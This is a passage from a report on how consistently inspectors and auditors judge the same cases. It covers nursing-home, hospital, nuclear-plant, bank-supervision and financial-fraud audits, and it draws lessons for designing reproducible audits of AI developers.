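Braithwaite and Braithwaite recognise a version of this objection, which is that an inspector with 500 rules has many more ways to cite a problem under the wrong one. They reply that this doesn't help a nursing home that inspectors have treated inconsistently. Their reply is fair when different rules carry different penalties, but it doesn't show that the American inspectors noticed fewer problems or judged them less consistently.

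Anyone comparing two AI audits should therefore compare the reasons for each failure as well as the ratings, because two auditors who fail a developer on "adequate safeguards" may have found unrelated weaknesses.

### How a long list can increase discretion

To find out why Australian inspectors agreed with each other more, the researchers watched 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States. After a visit, an Australian team went through all 31 standards and listed the evidence for and against each. If it had too little evidence on a standard, it had to collect more. The team then had to explain its ratings to the home's managers.

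American teams could not do this with a thousand rules. Typically they discussed the problems they had found and then looked for a rule to cite for each one. The team leader marked all the other rules as met, without reading them or asking whether anyone had checked. One inspector said the team used about 10% of the state's rules repeatedly and never used most of the others.

In one home, the team marked every dietary rule as met because the food problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. A dietician came back two weeks later and found that the home was breaking many of the same rules.

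The long list also gave inspectors more discretion, although legislators had meant it to give them less. One inspector explained that a team could cite a problem under a rule the home had broken the year before, which made it a repeat violation. The team could also cite it under a minor rule with no real consequences, or under both. The choice depended partly on how hard the inspectors thought the home had been trying.

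Detailed instructions for collecting evidence had similar problems. American inspectors had a long questionnaire for residents, but some residents were exhausted before the end, so inspectors skipped the later questions or made up the answers. If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, managers could raise the count by wheeling in residents who were asleep.

In a New York study, one inspector looked at how staff were treating a resident's bedsore and found that the care was poor and the sore was getting worse. The instructions said to check only the medical chart, so the researchers treated this as an incorrect departure from the procedure, although the inspector had found a real problem.

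These observations are good evidence that American inspectors didn't check every rule, but weaker evidence that the number of rules caused the difference in agreement, because the two systems differed in many other ways. Australian inspectors relied more on what residents told them, had fewer set procedures and didn't have to select residents at random. In addition, 93% of directors of Australian homes had attended a course on the standards, and the groups that might have disputed the wording had negotiated it themselves.

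Some American results support a short list. In a pilot in Wisconsin, five pairs of nursing-home professionals rated nine homes on 11 criteria, with a reliability coefficient of 0.78. Their ratings had no statistically significant relationship with the number of failures that government inspectors had recorded in the same homes. The pairs were using a research measure and had no enforcement decisions to consider, which could also explain their reliability. A trial in which inspectors from one agency used either a short or a long list in the same homes would separate the effect of list length from that of enforcement.

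### Agreement from shallow digging

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also admit that Australian inspectors may have agreed because they didn't look very closely. Under one standard, homes were supposed to help residents keep control of their financial affairs. To rate it, inspectors asked the responsible staff member how the home handled residents' money, looked at some documents and asked residents whether they had any problems. These inspectors usually reached the same rating, but one who audited every account might have found fraud and given a different rating.

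Medication is a clearer example because the American inspectors did check it more thoroughly. They watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors didn't do these systematic checks on a first visit and consistently missed such errors. On this point the American inspections were more useful, regardless of how often inspectors agreed with each other.

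Braithwaite and Braithwaite also tested the standards' validity by asking 410 directors of nursing to rate their own homes soon after an inspection. On average, the directors agreed with 92% of the official teams' ratings. This is encouraging, but the check wasn't independent because many of the directors probably already knew the teams' ratings. Neither side would have known about problems that only a deeper investigation could find.

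In the late 1990s Australia replaced the 31 standards with an accreditation system that had 44 expected outcomes, so the study's figures apply to a system that no longer exists. In 1995 Braithwaite and Braithwaite had already noticed growing pressure for standards that looked more scientific, and they described the consensus behind the 31 standards as the achievement of "a very short period of history".

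### Dutch inspectors and the meaning of "slight risk"

Dutch studies suggest that neither broad nor detailed criteria are enough to make inspectors agree. *Evaluating instruments for regulation of health care in the Netherlands* (Tuijn, Robben and colleagues, 2011) compared two forms that the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate used, one lightly structured and one highly structured. With the lightly structured form, inspectors discussed very different topics from one visit to the next and sometimes left out known warning signs. But with both forms, the same rating did not always mean the same thing.

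An earlier Dutch study, which Boyd and colleagues cite, found statistically significant differences between nursing-home inspectors on 14 of 25 criteria. The nursing-home form was the highly structured one, but its detail did not eliminate disagreement.

In *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments* (Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2014), inspectors rated each criterion as no risk, slight risk, high risk or very high risk. To help them choose, the form listed possible problems that they could tick. The criterion for pressure ulcers (bedsores) had eight, including an inadequate protocol and a lack of staff training.

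One tick suggested a slight risk, so "slight risk" could mean any of eight things. Two ticks generally suggested a high risk, and four or more a very high risk. The form gave no general guidance for three ticks. Ticking was optional, and inspectors could choose any rating on the basis of "other arguments", so the apparent scoring rule left them almost complete freedom.

One of the study's written cases shows how much ticking the checklist depended on judgement. A 25-bed nursing home had general instructions on pressure ulcers but was still developing its protocol. It offered no training on pressure ulcers and didn't record early signs. Inspectors checked four residents' files, and two contained agreements about treatment, which staff didn't always carry out. A strict inspector could tick five problems, which would make the risk very high. A more lenient one might accept the instructions as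 a temporary protocol and two files out of four as good enough. The former inspectors who set the reference answer chose "high risk".

### Changing the form or holding a meeting

Tuijn and colleagues tested two ways to improve agreement between inspectors. In a randomised trial, some inspectors used the existing form and others used a revised one, which described good practice instead of problems and made ticking compulsory. Fifteen inspectors completed the trial with the existing form and nine with the revised one. They all rated the same 16 cases, half on pressure ulcers and half on the professionalism of staff.

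The inspectorate then held a consensus meeting with 15 inspectors. The organisers displayed written cases on large boards, and the inspectors had 30 minutes per topic to agree on how to rank four cases by risk. They had to give reasons, and could move a case only if everyone agreed. Afterwards they rated 16 new but similar cases with the original form.

The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that came from real differences between cases:

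reliability = case variance / (case variance + inspector variance + remaining variance)

Inspector variance measures differences in strictness. The remaining variance covers everything else, such as two inspectors disagreeing about one particular case.

| | Pressure ulcers | Professionalism |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Revised form | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Original form, after the meeting | 0.54 | 0.59 |

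These figures are low partly because the researchers used only cases of slight or high risk. This selection was realistic, since the inspectorate mostly visited homes it already considered risky, but it made the task harder than distinguishing excellent homes from terrible ones.

The revised form changed how inspectors disagreed without reducing the disagreement much. For professionalism, the remaining variance fell from 0.39 to 0.22, but inspector variance rose from 0.08 to 0.22. Individual inspectors had therefore become more predictable, but they differed more in strictness. Compulsory ticking may have made each inspector apply their own threshold more consistently. Only nine inspectors used the revised form, so a few unusually strict or lenient ones could also have produced this result.

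The meeting appears to have helped more. It also revealed reasons for disagreement that better wording would not remove. Some inspectors never gave a "no risk" rating. Others avoided "very high risk" because they wanted to keep a good relationship with the home, and some wrote no report if they thought the home would improve without one. Managers would have to decide whether inspectors may do these things.

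However, the meeting also made inspectors too strict. For pressure ulcers, their average rating went from 0.06 points below the reference answers to 0.37 above them. For professionalism, it went from 0.26 below to 0.85 above, which is almost a full step on the four-step scale. Tuijn and colleagues report that validity improved, based on the correlation between inspectors' ratings and the reference answers, which rose from 0.35 to 0.45 for pressure ulcers and from 0.34 to 0.48 for professionalism. But a correlation doesn't change when all the ratings rise by the same amount. After the meeting, inspectors were better at ranking the cases, which they had practised there, but judged the seriousness of the cases less accurately.

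The reliability figure for professionalism after the meeting is also doubtful. The average rating was 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 4, so the variance can't exceed (4 − 3.81) × (3.81 − 1), or about 0.53, but the three variances in the calculation add up to 0.70. The cause may be the statistical model's assumption that the case variance was the same before and after the meeting. The result for pressure ulcers doesn't have this problem.

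The comparison was also not randomised. Inspectors who attended the meeting may have been keener than those who did not, and they had already practised on the first set of cases. The evidence for consensus meetings is promising but weaker than that from Seattle's randomised trial of peer review.

### What extra inspectors add

Tuijn and colleagues also calculated what would happen if several inspectors rated each case separately and the inspectorate averaged their ratings. If one inspector's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of n inspectors is

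n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For pressure ulcers, this gives the following results:

| Inspectors | Without the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

One inspector who has attended the meeting is about as reliable as two who haven't. If the improvement is real and lasts, a meeting is a much cheaper way to gain reliability than sending a second inspector on every visit. Each additional inspector adds less reliability than the one before, and Tuijn and colleagues note that the benefit declines after three.

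The formula assumes that inspectors don't discuss the case. In practice they would, and Tuijn and colleagues expect this to increase agreement further. But they also warn that a senior or forceful inspector can persuade colleagues to accept a wrong answer. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that inspectors share. After the meeting, the average of five inspectors' judgements would have been very consistent but still too strict.

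### Ten cases from English hospitals

Boyd and colleagues studied group size with many more inspectors. In 2013 and 2014, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, was testing a new way to inspect hospitals that moved from a detailed checklist towards expert judgement within broad standards. Inspectors rated services in five domains (safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership) as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate.

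The researchers asked 286 inspectors to read the ten extracts mentioned at the start of this report, assign each extract to a domain and rate it. They then simulated groups on a computer by combining inspectors' individual answers and taking the majority, breaking ties at random, so the results don't reflect any group discussion.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Individuals | Simulated groups of five |
|---|---|---|
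| Rating | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Domain | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Larger groups agreed more on both questions, but the improvement was much greater for domains. Individual inspectors already agreed fairly well on ratings, so there was less room to improve. For domains, alpha was 0.46 in groups of three and 0.51 in groups of four, so each extra person improved agreement by less. The mix of professions in a group made hardly any difference.

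These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only ten extracts. For groups of five, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.57 to 0.95 for ratings and 0.33 to 0.75 for domains.

The two rows are also not quite comparable, because alpha can count "good" versus "outstanding" as a minor disagreement, but not safety versus leadership. The English ratings can't be compared directly with the Dutch ones either, because the English extracts covered a wider range of performance.

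### Why five categories were hard to apply

Individual inspectors often disagreed about which of the five domains applied, even though five domains are easy to remember. Agreement was almost perfect on one extract (alpha = 0.94) but barely better than chance on another (0.07). These results count against the theory that a short list makes inspectors consistent.

The domains overlap, so inspectors who remember them all and agree about a problem can still count it against different ratings. If a hospital has no translators, for example, doctors may misunderstand a patient's symptoms, which makes care less safe and less effective, and the hospital is also failing to respond to the patient's needs. Similarly, American nursing-home inspectors could cite one problem under several rules.

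Merging effectiveness, caring and responsiveness into one domain would have raised alpha for groups of five from 0.55 to 0.72, but Boyd and colleagues could not rule out that this increase was due to chance. A merged domain would also give the public less information, since a hospital with kind staff and ineffective treatment might get the same rating as one with unkind staff and effective treatment.

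The broad rating labels caused difficulties too. Some inspectors thought "requires improvement" made little sense, because every service should be trying to improve. Some defined an outstanding service as one they would travel 100 miles to use. Inspectors also disagreed about whether to give credit to new managers who had begun to fix old problems. CQC's policy was to rate current quality, but some inspectors thought this was counterproductive and gave credit anyway.

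One inspection team assessed a department that had had three "never events" in six months. These are serious mistakes that hospitals should always be able to prevent. One team member asked how anyone could call the department good. Another replied that its measures to prevent further mistakes were the best they had ever seen. Both knew the same facts, so more evidence would probably not have settled the argument.

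Experience didn't reliably solve these problems. On one extract, inspectors who had seen more types of inspection agreed more, but on some others they agreed less.

### When a majority vote helps

On one extract, 51% of inspectors chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good". On another, 93% chose "good". The table shows how often two inspectors, or two groups of five inspectors deciding by majority vote, would agree in each case. It also includes a hypothetical case in which 70% choose the same rating. For simplicity, it assumes that inspectors choose between only two ratings.

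| Inspectors who choose the more common rating | Two individuals agree | Two groups of five agree |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 87% | 99% |
| 70% | 58% | 73% |
| 51% | 50% | 50% |

Voting helps when most inspectors favour the same answer. When inspectors are evenly split, the result depends on who happens to be in the group, and two groups of five will reach the same answer only half the time. Adding auditors is therefore a poor way to make results more reproducible on an AI audit item that divides auditors evenly.

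A majority can also be wrong. If 70% of inspectors misjudge a service in the same way, a group of five will vote for the wrong rating about 84% of the time. The group's rating is then more reproducible than an individual's but less likely to be correct.

Real groups can share evidence, which a simulated vote can't do. In the Australian study, agreement on the homelike environment rose when the nurse and the team compared notes, partly because one side sometimes knew something the other had missed. CQC's inspectors met twice a day for the same purpose. However, Boyd and colleagues saw some meetings that were too short, some in which a few people did most of the talking, and some that left inspectors disagreeing more. The discussions also focused on ratings, although inspectors had more trouble with domains.

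A typical hospital inspection produced 40 separate ratings, which CQC combined into higher-level ones. One team leader was amazed that the team had disagreed on only one of the 40. This shows that the team could reach a consensus, but a second team might have reached a different one. Boyd and colleagues suggest that one or two questionable ratings should not be enough to change the overall result, and they doubt that CQC's method for combining ratings prevented this.

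Since the pilot, CQC has updated its training and guidance and extended versions of the model to other services. In late 2023 it began to introduce a new framework, which kept the five domains and four ratings but added 34 "quality statements" and numerical scores for the evidence. The scores make it easier to see how a hospital got its rating, but inspectors then had to match their evidence to 34 statements, when earlier inspectors had struggled to match it to five domains. CQC could test whether this affected agreement by giving a new group of inspectors the same ten extracts.

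## Nuclear plants and banks: written procedures and inspector discretion

English hospital inspectors disagreed partly because their few broad categories left a lot to interpretation. American nuclear inspectors have 52 written inspection procedures, yet their regional offices record very different numbers of problems. It is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the plants or the inspectors. Banking offers a better test of whether inspectors differ, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same American banks.

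### From a pool of oil to a colour

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has used its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. *Nuclear Power* (2013), by the federal auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the process worked at the time.

Part of it needs little judgement. Companies report 17 performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and numerical thresholds determine whether each one is green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing risk.

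Inspections leave more to the discretion of NRC staff. Resident inspectors work at each plant and specialists visit from four regional offices, so inspectors don't choose whom to inspect, unlike pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat, who can. All plants get the same 46 baseline procedures, but each procedure covers a range of activities, and inspectors choose which to check and how many, based partly on each activity's importance to safety and the time since it was last checked.

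Suppose an inspector finds a pool of oil beside a diesel generator. The NRC then has to answer several questions.

| Question | What the guidance provides | What staff decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a performance deficiency? | A definition: the company missed a requirement or standard and could have foreseen and prevented this | What the company should have foreseen |
| Is it more than minor? | Screening questions | How the answers apply to this leak |
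| How serious is it? | A risk assessment that ends in a colour | How much the leak reduced safety at this plant |
| Does it reflect a wider weakness? | Three areas to consider, such as human performance | Whether one of them contributed |
| What happens next? | A matrix that turns colours into a level of oversight | Little, except in the worst cases |

The NRC records a "finding" only if the problem is more than minor. If the company discovers a green problem and is already fixing it, the finding doesn't count against the plant. But the NRC may decide that a problem such as a pool of oil was obvious without the company looking for it, so staff also have to judge whether the company deserves credit for the discovery.

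A panel reviews any finding that might be worse than green. Its members must agree on what the company did wrong, how serious it was and which requirement it may have broken. The company can contest the preliminary colour in writing or at a conference before the panel decides the final colour, and headquarters must approve any penalty.

Green findings get much less review. Regional branch chiefs, who each supervise the inspectors at two or three plants, largely decide whether a problem counts as a finding. The panel never sees problems they call minor, so although it can correct a rating that is too harsh, it can't correct a region's mistaken dismissal of a serious problem.

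### Four regions with different counts

GAO compared the regions' records from 2000 to 2012. In the table, "low-level" includes green findings and the least severe class of violations, and "serious" includes everything above those.

| | Northeast | Southeast | Midwest | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Low-level findings per reactor | 97 | 57 | 131 | 154 |
| Low-level findings per 1,000 inspection hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
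| Serious findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Reactors in a company fleet | 62% | 94% | 71% | 24% |

Inspectors in the West recorded 2.7 times as many low-level findings per reactor as those in the Southeast. NRC officials suggested several explanations other than differences in strictness, but most of them don't fit the data.

The West had 2.3 times as many findings per inspection hour, so more inspection hours alone don't explain the gap. (GAO puts the gap at more than 3.5 times because it also divides the hourly rate by the number of reactors. This exaggerates the difference, since the hourly rate already accounts for the extra hours spent inspecting more reactors.) Extra scrutiny of troubled reactors doesn't explain the gap either, because reactors in both regions spent an average of about 11 quarters under increased oversight. The West's reactors were also about five years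 younger on average, so problems from aging are an unlikely explanation.

Company fleets are a more plausible explanation. A company that runs several plants can apply lessons from one to the others. The Southeast had the most reactors in fleets and the West the fewest, but the Midwest had a larger share in fleets than the Northeast and still had more findings. Officials also mentioned poor maintenance, but GAO couldn't get the data to test this.

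Some regions may also have been stricter than others. NRC officials, including some inspectors in the West, told GAO that the western office pursued low-level findings more aggressively and that branch chiefs interpreted "more than minor" differently. Regions could also combine several problems into one finding or record them separately. If three pumps had the same faulty valve, one office might record one finding and another might record three.

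The serious findings support this explanation. If western plants had been 2.7 times worse than southeastern ones at every level of severity, the West would have had about 110 serious findings, but it had 46. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the plants could differ mainly in minor problems, and headquarters' involvement may have made the regions' serious findings more alike.

Four low-level findings with the same underlying cause within a year could still lead the NRC to declare a wider problem, which takes extra work to resolve. The NRC did this at 86% of western plants and 39% of southeastern ones between 2001 and 2012.

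### How a region develops its own standard

Inspectors are supposed to learn from past cases, but the NRC's databases made this difficult. Manufacturers use different names for the same pump, such as "auxiliary feedwater pump" and "emergency feedwater pump", so an inspector who knew only one name would miss some relevant cases. Several resident inspectors told GAO that they relied on conversations with a small group of colleagues, often in the same branch, and that these could strongly influence how they saw a potential finding.

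This could make inspectors within a region agree with one another while inspectors in different regions increasingly disagree. An agency that compared only inspectors from the same office would then overestimate how reproducible its inspections were.

The NRC had known about the differences since at least 2006, when an internal review found that each region followed the guidance but had its own culture. The NRC responded with more training. From 2009, inspectors and branch chiefs visited other regions, but the NRC said it had reviewed too few activities to draw conclusions about the whole agency.

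GAO recommended a comprehensive analysis of the causes, and the NRC agreed. By April 2014, the NRC had run a tabletop exercise in which staff from headquarters and all four regions used its guidance to try to identify deficiencies and rate their significance correctly. If all the staff reviewed the same cases, differences between plants could not explain differences in their answers.

According to GAO, the NRC confirmed in a December 2014 report that regions applied some of the guidance differently. The report suggested changes to procedures, standardised training and more self-assessment. In March 2015 the NRC was still considering what to change. GAO doesn't report how often the participants agreed, so it's unclear how much of the regional gap these differences explain.

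In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaks had badly corroded the head of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. NRC inspectors had not regularly looked for such corrosion, so a second inspector from any region would probably have missed it too, and closer agreement between inspectors would not have helped. Inspectors now check for it regularly.

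An independent measure of plant quality would help show whether the gap between western and southeastern plants comes from worse plants or stricter inspectors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body, evaluates each plant about every two years but keeps its reports confidential. If it rated western plants as highly as southeastern ones, stricter inspectors would be the more likely explanation.

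### Two supervisors for the same bank

Bank supervisors summarise an on-site examination in a CAMELS rating. The name stands for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each component and the bank as a whole from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and make it harder for the bank to open branches or merge.

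American banks can choose their supervisor by choosing a state or national charter, and weak banks might prefer a lenient supervisor, so comparing two supervisors' average ratings would not show which is stricter. But under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining most healthy state-chartered banks. The federal supervisor is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Examinations take place every 12 or 18 months, depending mainly on the bank's size.

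Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the following year, used this schedule to measure strictness. In simplified form, their model is

rating = bank's usual level + general level that quarter + gap × F + remaining variation

where F is 1 for a federal examination and 0 for a state one. The model compares each bank with itself. A bank's health can change between examinations, but it has no reason to be systematically worse when the federal examiners' turn comes. Across thousands of banks, such changes should cancel out.

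The study covers about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors' ratings averaged 0.095 points worse, about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's ratings over time. That is equivalent to rating about one bank in ten a point worse and the rest the same.

The gap was largest for management (0.119 points), where examiners probably have the most discretion, and smallest for liquidity (0.057). It was still 0.074 for capital adequacy, which is much easier to quantify, so examiners can apparently agree on a ratio and still differ on whether it is good enough.

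Federal supervisors made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades, about 1.6 times as many as state supervisors. (The paper's abstract says "almost twice as frequently".) State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades.

### Why state supervisors were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations by checking where and when the gap was larger.

State supervisors may want to protect local jobs and lending. Consistent with this, the gap was about 50% larger when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and it also grew when house prices were weak. Supervisors therefore disagreed most when banks were most likely to be in trouble.

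A lack of resources may also make state supervisors miss problems. The gap was somewhat smaller in states that had more experienced examiners or spent more of their budget on training. However, neither the number of examiners per bank nor the budget relative to the assets supervised made a clear difference.

The researchers found no evidence that corruption explained lenient supervision. States with more convictions of corrupt officials did not have more lenient bank supervisors. Supervisors were stricter in states where examiners often left for jobs in finance, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners went easy on potential employers.

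That last result is hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues take it as evidence for the resources explanation and against corruption, because they treat moves into finance as a sign that a state has good examiners. The 2012 version of their paper, however, attributed some of the differences between states to regulatory capture, where an industry gains influence over its regulator. The rotation provides strong evidence that the gap exists, but the evidence for its causes comes from comparing states that differ in many other ways.

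### Whether the stricter supervisor was right

A gap in strictness could mean either that federal supervisors were too harsh or that state supervisors were too lenient. Agarwal and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. A bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" if federal supervisors had previously rated it worse than state supervisors had. A one-standard-deviation increase in this difference raised the likelihood by about 40%.

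But a problem bank is one with a CAMELS rating of 4 or 5, so this test checks the supervisors' ratings against their own ratings. Bank failures are better evidence. The gap was larger in states where more banks failed, though a weak local economy could have caused both the failures and the leniency. The researchers accept that they can't establish cause and effect here.

Banks' reported expenses, profits and bad loans also began to shift in the two quarters before a federal examination, which the researchers interpret as preparation for a tougher examiner. If banks were making themselves look better, the true gap in strictness is larger than the measured one. An AI developer that knew which auditor was next could prepare in the same way, so a regulator might fix the order of auditors in advance but not name each one until the audit begins.

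Alternation also meant that the tougher federal supervisors examined these banks less often. They had generally done every examination before it began, but did only half afterwards. This is probably why the banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to similar banks outside the scheme. Rotating auditors can reveal which ones are lenient, but some companies will get lenient audits in the meantime.

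### What rotation can measure

The banking study also shows that a comparison without rotation can be misleading. Across all American banks and thrifts (savings banks), Federal Reserve ratings were 0.188 points worse than state ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for measures such as profits and bad loans. When they compared each bank with itself and allowed for changes over time, the gap fell to 0.103, so almost half of the apparent strictness had come from differences between the banks.

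The NRC's regional counts have the same problem, and researchers can't correct for it with the existing data because each plant stays in one region. The NRC moves its resident inspectors to a different plant every seven years, so comparing a plant's findings before and after a change of inspector could show how much individual inspectors differ. To measure differences between regions, the NRC would also have to exchange branch chiefs between them, since branch chiefs largely decide what counts as a finding.

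Alternating federal and state examinations measures the average difference in strictness, which is only part of reproducibility. Suppose federal examiners rate 10 of 100 banks one point worse than state examiners would, and rate the rest the same. The average gap is 0.10 points, and the two agree on 90 banks. If federal examiners instead rate 30 banks one point worse and 20 one point better, the average gap is still 0.10, but the two agree on only 50. Alternating examinations can't distinguish these cases, because a bank may have changed in the year between examinations. Distinguishing them would require federal and state examiners to rate the same banks at the same time.

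A regulator could have two AI auditors alternate between developers, with half the developers starting with each auditor so that a general improvement in models doesn't coincide with one auditor's turn. The main difficulty is the small number of developers. If AI audit ratings varied as much as bank ratings and the gap were the same size, each auditor would have to complete about 85 audits before the gap was twice its standard error:

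2 × 0.31 × √(2/85) ≈ 0.095

With six developers and quarterly audits, this would take about seven years. A gap twice as large would show up in less than two.

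## Financial audits: fraud checklists and the auditor's judgement

Private accounting firms audit the accounts of American companies, and since the 1970s researchers have studied whether two auditors would judge the same company alike. Many firms introduced standard checklists and audit plans to make their auditors' judgements more consistent. Standardization may do harm when managers are hiding fraud. In two experiments, auditors who used a checklist were less suspicious of a fraudulent company than auditors who had no checklist.

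### Judging the same controls

A company's internal controls are its procedures for preventing or catching errors and theft, such as having one employee approve wages and another pay them. Auditors who trust the controls can test fewer transactions, so their early judgement of the controls affects the rest of the audit. *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments* (Ashton, 1974) and *Expert Judgment in Audit Program Planning* (Joyce, 1976) began a series of experiments on how consistently auditors make such judgements.

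Researchers in this field typically use same-record comparisons, giving every auditor the same written profiles of a payroll system and comparing the ratings. They often measure agreement by correlation, which shows whether two auditors rank the systems similarly but, as with the Dutch inspectors' ratings, not whether one is generally stricter than the other.

Experience doesn't clearly make auditors agree more. In an Australian study of payroll controls, Yetton and Zimmer (1982) found that experience slightly reduced agreement, as Joyce had also found. They also cite earlier research that found a slight increase. Auditors' dogmatism and tolerance of ambiguity affected their assessments too, although previous studies of financial judgements had found no effect of personality.

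Standard procedures might lead auditors to the same judgements even if experience doesn't. Mock and Turner's *Internal Accounting Control Evaluation and Auditor Judgment* helped persuade the managers of Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., a large accounting firm, to adopt a more structured approach. Another firm, Touche Ross, used a table of liquidity and net worth to decide which opinion to give on a savings and loan association. Two auditors with the same figures would get the same answer from the table, even if the association had falsified the figures.

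### A fraudulent company and an honest one

Auditors often assess the risk of fraud with a list of "red flags", or warning signs, such as a board that one family controls. Pincus (1989) gave some auditors a questionnaire of this kind and had others judge without it. Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, summarises the results:

- In a case without fraud, the questionnaire had no significant effect on the auditors' risk assessments.
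- In a case with fraud, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those who did not.

Using both cases was important because a tool that makes auditors less suspicious of every company could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough false alarms about honest ones. Pincus found no clear benefit of that kind to offset the harm in the fraud case.

The auditors themselves may not have noticed a problem. *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99* (Moyes, 2007) reports that about half of Pincus's respondents used red flags in their work, and that only those respondents thought red flags were very effective.

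### Standard checklists and standard plans

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, tested two tools at once. They gave 69 auditors a case based on a fraud that had led to enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The auditors rated the risk of fraud and then designed an audit programme, a list of the tests they would carry out.

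Only some of the auditors received a standard risk checklist. Separately, some started from a standard audit programme, while others wrote their own. The researchers compared the finished programmes with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and asked whether the auditors wanted to consult a fraud specialist.

Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it, even though the case was a real fraud. Auditors who started from the standard programme designed less effective tests for fraud and were no more willing to ask a specialist for help.

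Auditors who rated the risk higher didn't plan better tests either, but they were keener to consult a specialist. The checklist could therefore cause harm by making auditors less likely to ask for help. Auditors need that help most when their own plan would miss the fraud.

The experiment measured the quality of the plans but not their similarity. A standard programme probably makes plans more similar, since every auditor starts from the same list. If so, the auditors with the standard programme were more reproducible but less effective. The study had only about 17 auditors for each of its four combinations of tools. It also included no honest company, so it can't show whether the checklist would have prevented false alarms.

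### How a list could lower suspicion

In Seattle, putting violations on a checklist had no detectable effect on how often inspectors cited them. A fraud checklist might actually make an audit worse, for several reasons.

One possible reason a checklist could make auditors less worried about fraud is that most answers on a long list are reassuring. Suppose an auditor without a list notices four facts about a company, two of them alarming. A colleague with a 19-item list notices the same two alarming facts but also writes "no" 17 times. If both auditors count alarming facts, they will be equally worried. If they go by their overall impression, the colleague will be much less worried, because only about a tenth of the colleague's answers are alarming, compared with half of the facts the first auditor noticed. Pincus similarly suggested that auditors without the questionnaire concentrated on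 bad signs, while those with it considered a more balanced set.

Some of this reassurance is justified, since a company that faces no threat of bankruptcy has less reason to cheat. But managers need only one way to commit fraud, and 17 reassuring answers about other matters don't rule it out.

Wood proposes a different explanation. Auditors compare a company with their mental picture of a typical fraudulent one, which the checklist reinforces. They then treat anything that doesn't match the picture as a sign of honesty, even if it has nothing to do with fraud. Psychologists call this "dilution" because irrelevant facts weaken the effect of relevant ones.

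Auditors may also stop looking once they have finished the list. Pincus suggested that questionnaire users may have considered fewer relevant clues than auditors who did not use one. A standard plan can limit testing in the same way. Suppose managers add five fake sales to the last week of a year with 10,000 sales, and the standard plan tells the auditor to check 60 sales at random. The chance of picking at least one fake sale is about 3%. A worried auditor who doubles the sample raises it to only about 6%. An auditor who thinks about when managers would be desperate to meet a target could instead check every sale in the last week.

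### A test with 140 auditors

Wood tested the dilution explanation with 140 senior auditors at Big Four accounting firms. They read about a fictional textbook publisher and rated its risk of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher). In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chairman's family held four of the seven board seats. In the low-risk version, managers had fixed salaries and six directors came from outside the company.

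About half of the auditors also read six irrelevant facts, such as the publisher's cancellation of one of its 11 holidays. About half used a checklist of 19 warning signs. The table gives the average rating in each group, with the standard deviation (how far ratings spread around the average) in brackets.

| Version of the case | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, relevant facts only | 7.00 (1.06) | 6.07 (1.16) |
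| High risk, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 (0.89) | 6.60 (1.12) |
| Low risk, relevant facts only | 5.58 (1.87) | 5.61 (1.34) |
| Low risk, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 (1.07) | 5.37 (1.61) |

Adding irrelevant facts lowered checklist users' ratings by an average of 0.63 points and raised the other auditors' ratings by 0.15. Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgement, even when the risk was high. The statistical support is weak. The result is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The experiment also failed to support Wood's two other predictions.

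The averages also support a more favourable view of the checklist. In the high-risk version with irrelevant facts, the two groups' ratings were almost identical. Checklist users showed more dilution in that version mainly because they had been more suspicious when all the facts were relevant. They also distinguished the high-risk company from the low-risk one better, rating it about 1.6 points higher, compared with about 0.8 for the other auditors. That difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest worse judgement.

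The standard deviations are at most a hint that the checklist made auditors' ratings more alike, because each group had only 15 to 20 auditors. When the case included irrelevant facts, as any real audit would, checklist users' ratings were closer together than those of auditors without the checklist in both versions. Without the irrelevant facts, checklist users' ratings were much further apart in the low-risk version.

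The evidence that checklists make auditors less accurate therefore comes mainly from Pincus and from Asare and Wright. Wood did not replicate their main finding, because checklist users in that study were not clearly less suspicious of the high-risk company.

### Redesigned lists and other aids

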